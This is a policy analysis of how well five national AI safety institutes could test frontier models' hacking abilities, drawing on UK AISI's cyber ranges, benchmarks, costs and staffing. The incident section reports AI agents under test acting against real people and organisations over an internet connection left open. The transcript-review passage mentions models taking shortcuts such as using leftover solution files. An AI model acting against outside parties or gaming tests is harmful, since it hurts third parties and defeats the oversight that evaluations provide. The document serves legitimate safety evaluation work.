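# How well the AI safety institutes of Japan, Korea, Singapore, Canada and France can test the hacking abilities of AI models

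## What an offensive cyber test of an AI model involves, and who would run one

An offensive cyber test of an AI model measures how well the model can attack computer systems. Testers have the model try to find, exploit or chain security weaknesses in machines built or reserved for the purpose, and they record how far it gets. Most interest is in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. Developers run these tests on their own models, and specialist firms, university groups and a few governments run them too. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of frontier models since 2023.

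Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France have each set up a small public institute to study the safety of advanced AI, and each has a national cyber agency. The institutes would need the right skills, machines and permissions to measure a new model's hacking ability themselves.

Governments have a practical reason to find out early how well a model can hack. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between closed models, which only their developers can run, and open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, as time to prepare. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems before the same abilities become available without safeguards. A country that can't measure either kind of model has to rely on someone else's estimate of the lag.

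### Three kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle. Testers hide a string of text, the "flag", behind a security weakness, and a model solves the puzzle by returning the string. For example, a bakery's website might display whichever order number appears in the web address, without checking who is looking. The flag is in the delivery note for order 1, which belongs to the baker. A model solves this puzzle by noticing the missing check, requesting order 1 and returning the flag.

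Such tasks are easy to score, and testers can grade them by difficulty. UK AISI has 96 of them in four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", which means problems for people with ten or more years in the field. Their weakness, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, is that each one isolates a single skill, while a real attack strings together dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, also gives lack of realism and poor representation of defensive monitoring as two of the reasons the institute moved from adapting public puzzles to building its own networks.

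Exploit-development tests start from a known vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is an input or program that lets an attacker use that flaw. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of this type, the model receives the flawed code, an input that triggers the flaw, a short description and an environment to work in. As a harmless example, suppose a picture viewer crashes when a file's stated width is larger than its actual width. The model gets the viewer's code and one such faulty picture, and it has to produce a picture that makes the viewer open the pocket calculator instead. Crashing a program is often easy, but controlling what it does as a result is hard.

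*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) splits that hard part into 16 steps. Its 41 tasks use real, already repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The lowest steps only require the model to reach the faulty line of code and cause a crash. Higher steps require it to read and write memory that should be out of bounds, and the top step is arbitrary code execution, where the target runs whatever code the attacker chooses. A program checks each step, for instance by placing a random number in memory and seeing whether the exploit can read it back, so no human or AI has to judge whether the model succeeded. The model also sees the patch that fixed the flaw, so the benchmark measures exploitation but not the discovery of unknown flaws.

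Their results, from May 2026, varied widely by model. Eight publicly available models reached the faulty code and often crashed it, but only one achieved arbitrary code execution, on a single flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the public could not use, achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws. By July the most capable models averaged 20 of 41, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on a Chinese model.

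The most realistic tests use a cyber range, an isolated network of machines built to be attacked, where a model can attempt a whole intrusion from entry to goal. A range might imitate the network of a fictional town library, with a front-desk computer, a staff file server and a database of borrowers. The model starts at the front desk and must retrieve a dummy record from the database. It has to work out which machines exist, find a password that a librarian left in an old memo, use it to get into the file server, and discover there how the server connects to the database. None of these steps is very difficult by itself, but the model will not reach the record if it loses track of what it is doing partway through.

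UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, follows the same idea at a larger scale, with 32 steps through a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The institute estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how scorers group the steps into nine milestones, so that a model earns credit for partial progress. A stalled run remains hard to interpret, since the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may be bad at long tasks. The range is also easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately planted route to the goal. A newer range, described in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls and no planted route. Ranges are also available from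 outside government. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers several to anyone, along with software for running models on them and checking the evidence.

### One test from start to finish

A public institute that wants to know whether a new model could carry out the library intrusion unaided would begin by choosing tasks. It could draw on guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including all five covered here. The Network's *Best Practice*, a guide to automated testing, advises testers to write down what they want to measure before they run anything, and to check any borrowed test for two problems. These are saturation, where the best models all score so high that the test no longer separates them, and contamination, where the answers were in a model's training data. The institute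 might also add a few CTFs on stolen passwords and databases, so that if the model stalls at the file server, the testers can see whether it lacked one of those skills.

Next the testers place the model's working environment in virtual machines, cut off from the rest of the institute's systems, and decide whether to connect it to the internet. Real attackers have a connection and use it to download tools, but a connected model may look up the solution or reach systems that belong to other people. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents under test in July 2026 acted against real people and organisations over a connection that the testers had deliberately left open. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring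 and changed how it designs the tests.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the testers connect it to the library network through software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model tools, runs the commands it writes, and returns the output so that it can choose the next command. A model used this way is called an agent. For The Last Ones, the agent had the security tools of Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, and could condense its earlier record when a run grew long.

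The scaffold can change the result, so a score applies only to the combination of model and scaffold tested. In Lee and Brumley's experiment, GPT-5.5 used a flaw in one program to take control of the program's flow under the scaffold that every model shared, but it reached full code execution through that flaw only with its developer's own command-line tool.

Elicitation means adjusting the prompts, tools and settings until a test shows the most a model can do. The Network recommends using separate tasks for this tuning and for the published score. As a rule of thumb, 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks go to tuning and the rest to the final run. This works with a hundred small puzzles, but a single cyber range can't be split this way, which is one reason to want several.

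Testers also set a budget for each attempt, usually in tokens, the word fragments in which a model processes text. UK AISI has allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its easier puzzles, 50 million on harder ones and 100 million on a range. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that last limit, so a tester with a smaller budget would have underrated it. At mid-2026 prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, or $850 for ten runs, and an estimated $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. The larger expense for an institute is probably the people who build and maintain the range. Lee and Brumley instead capped the number of turns at 300, because a spending limit penalises expensive models and a time limit penalises those on slow servers.

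The testers also repeat every test, because the same model can fail a task once and solve it the next time. UK AISI usually makes five attempts at a puzzle and ten at a range. Kimi K3, the model in the joint British and American report, completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, which a single try would most likely have missed. How to combine the results depends on the threat as much as on statistics. An average describes typical performance, but a patient attacker who can retry for a few dollars cares about the best run.

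Finally, people read the transcripts, which record everything the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results. Software can scan transcripts for suspicious patterns, but people have to check its findings against their own reading of a sample. They look for refusals, signs that the model recognised the test, and shortcuts such as using a solution file that the builders forgot to delete. A faulty set-up can also lower the score. If the library model gave up because it refused to use the librarian's password, the institute still does not know how well it can hack.

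### What each kind of access allows a tester to conclude

All of this assumes that the institute has access to the model. If the weights are downloadable, it needs nobody's permission. It can keep the same version for years, retrain it and strip out its refusals, and the results show what any attacker with the hardware could also do. But open-weight models trail the frontier. In mid-2026 UK AISI estimated the lag on its cyber tests at four to seven months. It made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance, and thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open models as a result. An institute also needs the equipment to run a large model and has to configure it carefully, because a badly configured copy performs worse than the original.

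The public service is the version any customer can use, with the developer's filters switched on. If a model succeeds at a hacking task there, that is strong evidence, because it shows what an ordinary user could obtain. Failure is ambiguous. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails can hide the full extent of a model's abilities, and that usage limits may leave a tester with too few runs for a reliable figure.

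Some developers release their strongest models only to selected organisations. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, for example, gives restricted access to its Mythos models for cyber defence. Lee and Brumley tested Mythos Preview under a collaboration agreement. Without that access, their paper would have put the frontier at one flaw out of 41. Restricted access lets a tester report on the strongest models, as far as the terms permit, but access granted for defensive work might not cover testing offensive ability.

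With pre-release access, testers can report findings in time to influence the developer's safeguards or the release date. The usual constraint is time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with less than three weeks usually cannot design new tests, build scaffolds or rerun failures. A short window therefore favours institutes that have already built their tests. The developer may also change the model between the test and the release.

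A developer that grants restricted or pre-release access can also turn off the model's safeguards by supplying a version without the trained refusals, disabling the separate filters that block cyber requests, or both. This gives the best estimate of what the model could do if somebody defeated its protections. UK AISI and US CAISI tested closed American models with such filters disabled for the Kimi K3 comparison. Results with safeguards off do not describe the product that customers get. To measure how much the safeguards achieve, a tester has to run the tests with them on and off.

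Developers have security reasons to limit deeper access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, lists model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials among the risks. An institute that wants access to the strongest models has to persuade a company that it can keep them secure as well as test them.

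### Whose test, and which model

Readers can classify almost any published result by whose test the institute ran and which model it tested. The grid shows whom the tester depends on in each case.

| | Open-weight model | Closed model, public service | Closed model, special access (restricted, pre-release or safeguards off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Nobody, given hardware and staff | The developer's filters and usage limits | The developer's consent |
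| A partner's private test | The partner | The partner, plus the developer's filters and limits | The partner and the developer's consent |
| One's own test | Nobody, given the skill to build it | The developer's filters and usage limits | The developer's consent |

UK AISI's work on Zero Energy belongs at the bottom right because it used UK AISI's own range and models whose cyber safeguards were off. Lee and Brumley ran a public benchmark on models from the middle column and on one from the right. The same test can also fall in different rows depending on who runs it. The Last Ones, for example, is UK AISI's own range but a partner's range for US CAISI.

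The top left corner of the grid is the easiest place to start, and others can easily check the results. Work there trains staff and lets a government confirm published figures, but it is unlikely to reveal anything about the frontier that others do not already know. Moving down the grid takes people who can write good tests. The Network's guide offers limited help with that, because it covers existing tests but not how to build new ones or the special problems of testing agents.

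### The ten bodies

In each of the five countries the obvious candidates to run such a test are the AI institute and the national cyber agency:

- Japan: the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which sits within the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), and the National Cybersecurity Office.
- South Korea: the AI Safety Institute of the Republic of Korea (the Korean institute) and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA).
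- Singapore: the Singapore AI Safety Institute and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore.
- Canada: the Canadian AI Safety Institute (the Canadian institute), which the federal industry department leads, and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.
- France: the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA) and ANSSI, the national authority on cybersecurity and cyber defence.

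The Canadian institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, both use the abbreviation CAISI. The American body has published far more cyber testing, and a headline about "CAISI" and a Chinese model's hacking skills almost certainly refers to it. It appears here as US CAISI.

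## What a full test takes: the British example

UK AISI has published its methods, scores and some of its costs in enough detail for the five countries to compare their own testing against it. Its results on three ranges, The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, run from April to December 2026. In that time the best models went from sometimes completing an attack on a weakly defended network to completing one on a hardened network every time.

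### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones has 32 steps across four subnets (separate sections of a network), from a first survey of the machines to control of the whole company. A human expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, so the range tests only what a model can do after a break-in.

In April 2026 UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. Much of that gap comes from the three complete runs. They account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos Preview completed in total, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

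Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the new checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. If an institute had tested Mythos Preview only once, in April, its results would have been out of date a month later, even though no new product had appeared.

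At the same time, UK AISI's puzzles were becoming too easy for the newest models. The institute uses them to estimate the longest task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Only six of the puzzles take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. With larger budgets, success rates are so high that UK AISI cannot calculate a length.

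Building such a scale also takes expert labour. UK AISI timed human specialists on more than a third of the puzzles and used expert estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest puzzles.

### Zero Energy

UK AISI published its first results on Zero Energy, a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, on 1 December 2026. The range has no planted route to the goal. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists some of the controls that make it harder than The Last Ones: separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for malicious activity. The agent started without a login, and the testers gave it nothing but its objective, which was to gain administrative control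 of the research section.

Three OpenAI models took the test with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal on each of its 12 attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts and succeeded every time, while an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time, though it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours. Press headlines about a five-hour break-in refer to the fastest run.

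Both successful models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. This is a different ability from recognising a known weakness and applying a known technique, and a model has much less need for it on a range with a planted route.

The test did not show whether the models could have avoided detection, because no security team watched the network or responded to alarms. The builders also had to switch off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly inside their virtual machines. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

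UK AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the institute therefore treats the runs as starting from an assumed foothold inside the network, and the next version will test outside and inside starts separately. The error weakens any claim about breaking in from outside, but it does much less to weaken the finding that the models could work their way through a hardened network once inside.

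Other features of the set-up probably held the scores down. The agents had no internet access. Better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human giving directions might have improved the results. UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and two models solved it on its first use. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range still separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but with a pass rate of 100 per cent, the Astra models and anything stronger can be ranked only by time and cost. To match UK AISI, the five countries would therefore have to build new ranges continually, because any single range could stop separating the strongest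 models within months.

### What ten attempts can establish

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts in April, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. If the attempts are independent and the model has the same chance of success each time, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for that chance runs from 7 to 65 per cent. With a 7 per cent chance, the model would succeed three or more times in only about one in 40 sets of ten attempts. With a 65 per cent chance, it would succeed three times or fewer about equally rarely. The April score is therefore compatible with a model that nearly always fails and with one that succeeds two times in three.

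The same calculation gives these intervals for the published results:

| Range | Model | Reported in 2026 | Complete solutions | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July | 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% |
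| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The rise from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview is weak evidence by itself that the newer one is better. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would split their nine successes in twenty attempts at least that unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. Cooling Tower, which the newer version finished and the older one did not, is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

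Counting the steps completed in each run gives more information than recording only whether the run succeeded. But the steps differ in difficulty, and runs often stop at the same obstacle, so 32 steps provide much less information than 32 separate tests would.

More attempts narrow the interval slowly. A tester needs about 80 runs to estimate a success rate near 30 per cent to within ten percentage points either way, and about 320 to estimate it to within five. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that directs computing to tests whose results are still uncertain and stops those whose estimates are precise enough.

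For some decisions the wide interval hardly matters. One complete solution proves that a model can do the whole attack under the test conditions, which may be all a cyber agency needs to know before it warns companies. But small samples mislead in comparisons, for example when a government wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one, or whether an open-weight model has caught up.

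### The bill for computing

Testing one model on one range takes ten runs of 100 million tokens each, or a billion tokens. With Opus 4.6, the ten runs cost $850, or 85 cents per million tokens. UK AISI also priced ten runs with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, at about $460. The newest closed models cost more. In May, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, which would put ten full runs at around $4,250.

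Zero Energy gives actual spending for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, so twelve runs at that price would cost about $2,000. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429, so eleven would cost about $4,700.

Greater precision costs more, but not prohibitively. Measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points would take 80 runs, which cost about $6,800 at the Opus price and $34,000 at the Mythos price. The puzzles can cost more than the ranges. Five attempts at each of UK AISI's 96 puzzles, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, could use up to 24 billion tokens, or about $20,000 at 85 cents per million. Actual spending should be well below that, since a model stops when it finds the flag.

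These sums are small for a public budget, and each of the five countries could presumably afford them. Time is a harder constraint. According to Constantin, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, for only four days, from 10 to 13 November. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take more than a week one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. That required several copies of the range, each with its own machines, all working without faults on the days when OpenAI made the model available.

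### People, partners and permission

SpecterOps, an American security company, helped UK AISI build Zero Energy and worked on its earlier ranges. It now sells this service to others, and its *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom ones on request, and managed hosting that can run many copies at once. A small institute could therefore buy a good part of what took UK AISI years to assemble, or try to adapt a national cyber range if its country has one. Its own staff would still have to decide what to measure, connect the models, check the set-up for errors and read the transcripts. A purchased scenario that many customers use is also more likely than a private one to leak into training data.

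The institute had to recruit people to do this work, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with drawing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private employers. Ghanem says the institute moved towards automated tests early partly because developers offer only short periods of access to models before release. The institute commissioned custom puzzles before it began adapting public ones.

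UK AISI consulted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the counterpart of the cyber agencies in the five countries, on the harder ranges. The NCSC also helped to review Zero Energy's security design. An AI institute can judge whether an agent is working properly, but a cyber agency has a better idea of what a competently defended network looks like. Without that advice, testers risk building a network that is difficult in ways that real companies' networks are not.

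Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. It isn't asking for the power to set rules either. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute's aim as contributing expertise to an industry-wide effort. Developers cooperated in providing all the closed models in its strongest results. This is mildly encouraging for the five countries, since Britain got this far without a law that compels disclosure. But newer institutes have less to offer developers than Britain, which has three years of testing experience and tests that the companies may not have themselves.

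### Keeping the agents contained

A test of hacking ability also has to protect everyone outside it. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine cyber test, and so discovered that AI agents were acting against real people and organisations. UK AISI declared an incident, contained it within about an hour of discovery and published an account on 4 August. The institute had run the same challenge 122 times with several models, and agents acted this way in 10 of them.

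Such behaviour is easy to miss because it appears in about one run in twelve. If the rate were the same for every model, a tester who made only ten attempts would see no sign of it about 40 per cent of the time. A small institute could run a full set of tests, find nothing wrong and conclude that its arrangements were safe.

The open internet connection was one of several conditions that may have contributed. UK AISI had also disabled some of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI build into their models. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the technical report that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Each of these choices helps a test find the most a model can do but also makes an accident more likely.

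UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. Several of its teams worked on the new controls with support from the NCSC, and by 1 October it could resume most of its testing. It described the work as a first phase with more to do. It ran Zero Energy with internet access off throughout.

After this incident, institutes that have yet to run such tests have more to set up before they start. UK AISI caught the problem because its security team was watching the traffic leaving its research systems. An institute with a handful of evaluators would need someone else to do this monitoring, most plausibly its national cyber agency. Running the tests without internet access is simpler and removes most of the danger, but the score may then understate what an attacker could do.

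### Kimi K3: an assessment in seven days

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 shows how quickly well-equipped testers can work when a model appears without warning to governments. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so defenders could learn roughly what to expect before anyone could download the model.

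The two bodies tested K3 on one public benchmark, ExploitBench, and one cyber range, The Last Ones. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Unlike the best American models, K3 did not reach the top step, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

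So K3 was ahead of other open models and well behind the frontier. The evidence for that ordering is fairly good, because both tests gave the same order and the gaps were large. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is much less certain, because it rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of skill. The testers could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and they called the result preliminary.

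The week was enough because most of the work was already done. The Last Ones had been built, ExploitBench had been public since May, and both bodies had scores for earlier models to compare with K3's. An institute with no tests or earlier scores of its own could have started on 16 July and obtained a similar ExploitBench figure for K3, provided it had a working scaffold and staff who knew how to use it. It could have done the same for GLM-5.2, whose weights were public. The comparison with the strongest American models is harder to reproduce because it required testing them with their safeguards off, which an institute can do only if the developers agree.

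## What the institutes are set up and staffed to do

Japan's Cabinet Office compares the country's institute, J-AISI, with Britain's in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of draft slides from April on how to strengthen J-AISI. Britain's institute opened in November 2023 with £100 million, and by September 2025 it had more than 200 staff, about 90 of them specialists. J-AISI had 31 staff, some shared with other bodies, and 380 million yen from a supplementary budget, about 2 per cent of Britain's starting sum at the slides' exchange rate.

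The officials also sorted the world's institutes by strategy. The British and US governments build their own ability to test models. The European Union, with France as the example, works mainly through law and market rules. Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and their research communities. Japan hopes to combine all three approaches, with government and industry making benchmarks together and the government able to run them. These categories are simplified, but they fit where the five countries have placed their institutes.

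| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | Canada | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | February 2024 | November 2024 | May 2024, from a centre set up in 2022 | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Host | IPA, a public technology agency | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Federal industry department | No single host; two government offices steer it |
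| Legal status | Office inside a public agency | Part of a state-funded research institute; the AI Basic Act provides for it | University research centre | Part of a federal department | Grouping of existing public bodies |
| Staff | About 30, including part-timers (March 2026) | — | — | None given on its own page | Drawn from member bodies |
| Budget | ¥380m (fiscal 2024 supplementary), ¥8.8bn (fiscal 2025 supplementary) | — | S$50m for the whole centre, from 2022 | C$50m over five years, from 2024 | — |
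| Mandate | Evaluation methods, standards, national hub, international work | Risk analysis, evaluation methods, standards, international work | Research and tools for AI safety | Research, guidance, joint testing | Coordination of work on AI security, regulation and evaluation |
| Stated task of testing cyber abilities | Yes, in a government plan of July 2026 | Not by name in the Act | — | None on its own page | — |
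| Link to the cyber agency | National Cybersecurity Office is a member body | Both come under the science ministry | Both have ties to the digital ministry | None on its own page | ANSSI is a member |

A dash leaves the point open. It does not mean that the institute has published nothing.

### Japan's thirty people

J-AISI's secretariat is part of IPA, which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five technical bodies take part in its work. J-AISI's July overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026), describes two layers of committees above the staff. A conference of ministries, run by the Cabinet Office, agrees government policy on AI safety, and a steering committee under the institute's director decides the institute's programme. The director, Akiko Murakami, remains group chief data officer of the insurer SOMPO.

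The National Cybersecurity Office, Japan's national cyber agency, belongs to this structure, so J-AISI has a formal link to it. The farm, health and transport ministries have the same kind of link. J-AISI can consult the office, but the link does not provide staff who can build a cyber range.

The fullest account of the Japan AI Safety Institute's condition is its own *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025*, published on 31 March 2026. It lists about 30 full-time and part-time staff, compared with about 200 at UK AISI and about 60 each at US CAISI and the European Union's AI Office. The 30 worked in six teams. The security team's listed tasks were surveys and international coordination, while the technology team did technical verification and wrote surveys and guides. No team had the stated job of measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

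Over the previous year, the institute published or revised guides on evaluating AI systems, red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses), data quality and responding to AI incidents, as well as a handbook for companies that appoint a chief AI officer. It also worked on international standards. Much of this work helps companies keep their own AI products safe. Even the security publications mostly have this purpose. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems*, for example, catalogues attacks on AI systems, whereas an offensive cyber test measures how well a model can carry out attacks.

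J-AISI has acknowledged that AI specialists are scarce in Japan and elsewhere, and that limits on the employment terms the state can offer make hiring harder. Pay is probably only part of the problem, since UK AISI has recruited well on government salaries.

J-AISI's structure is also a constraint. It described itself as a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different rules and computer systems for handling information, and said the layers of governance above it make quick and flexible responses difficult. The structure could matter more for cyber testing than the headcount. UK AISI had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and a body that needs several members' agreement could spend much of a period that short on paperwork. A developer that lends an unreleased model will also want to know exactly who can see it, and that is harder to establish when staff work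 under several sets of rules.

Cabinet Office officials were blunter in slides dated a week after the report. They wrote that J-AISI lacked the resources and structure for technical evaluation, and had been unable to make its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. Other institutes had dedicated test environments and computing, and examined frontier models before release. J-AISI had not analysed models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions from a national security or cybersecurity standpoint. The officials blamed a shortage of staff and money, and said the institute had in effect produced only guides for companies.

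They gave two examples of J-AISI relying on others. The National Institute of Informatics, one of its member bodies, built datasets for making Japanese-language models safer, which J-AISI then shared abroad under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether a model produces harmful output, which J-AISI also published. This is apparently the "AI safety evaluation environment" of September 2025, which J-AISI described in its report as its own development. Contracting out is reasonable, and UK AISI also had help with Zero Energy, but UK AISI's own staff ran the tests and interpreted the results.

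### What Japan has changed since December 2025

On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200 at J-AISI, on a par with Britain's institute. The same day, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party published an urgent proposal. It wanted developers worldwide to entrust their models to J-AISI for evaluation before release, and it asked for stronger evaluation, particularly in cybersecurity. It also proposed letting the institute pay more than civil-service rates. Four days later the cabinet adopted the first Basic Plan for AI, which called for roughly doubling the staff immediately.

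The April slides set a slower schedule for these aims, with 60 people during fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, and 100 within three years. The institute was hiring researchers and engineers, and the Cabinet Office was asking ministries to lend it 13 officials for one to two years. Three of them would work on AI security and national security, and five on data quality, certification and guidelines for sectors such as health care and robotics. If the 13 posts were filled as planned, they would add more capacity for writing guidance than for testing attacks.

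J-AISI's funding has grown much faster than its staff. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided 8.8 billion yen to strengthen the institute, about 23 times the earlier 380 million. The money covers evaluation methods, computing and preparatory work on a dedicated environment for assessing frontier models before release. It also covers checks on Japanese-language output, guidelines for AI agents and research on the safety of robots that work beside people.

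Part of the new money will pass through the institute to companies. In *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), the economy ministry (METI) describes a project whose funds go from the Cabinet Office to the ministry, then to IPA, and then to private contractors. The ministry called J-AISI's staffing and budget weak, but its targets for the project were one guide and one risk-assessment tool for AI agents, three datasets, one evaluation program and a certification scheme. The planned benchmarks, which include a category for security and another for agents, could be useful groundwork, but the contractors may end up with more of the practical knowledge than J-AISI.

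*令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, from Japan's Cabinet Office, lists a separate line in the fiscal 2026 budget request for J-AISI and its partners to help make the use of AI agents secure. This work also concerns protecting AI systems more than measuring their hacking abilities.

The April roadmap left unclear whether J-AISI would do cyber testing. J-AISI planned to build an environment and use it to run its own assessments of how frontier AI could be misused. The roadmap listed making chemical and biological weapons, deepfakes and copyright infringement, followed by "etc.". For AI-driven cyberattacks, J-AISI's planned role was mainly to collect incident reports and share them with the National Cybersecurity Office and the defence ministry.

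That changed on 14 July, when Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) published the second Basic Plan, in which the government gave J-AISI the task of collecting information and conducting evaluations on the "cybersecurity performance of AI models". This is the clearest assignment of cyber testing to any of the five institutes in the published government plans and mandates considered here. The phrase could cover attack, defence or both. It comes in a passage about using frontier models to find flaws in government systems, though the same chapter lists autonomous cyberattacks among the risks to national security. The Cabinet Secretariat, which houses the National Cybersecurity Office, leads the cyber work, while the Cabinet Office leads the separate work of expanding J-AISI.

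The plan also called for more technical recruits and an evaluation environment, but its passage on staffing did not say how many people to hire. By July the institute had reorganised its six teams into three groups, for strategy and planning, evaluation research, and safety verification. Judging by its name, the safety verification group is closer to a testing team than anything in the March structure, but the overview does not give its size or the kinds of test it runs.

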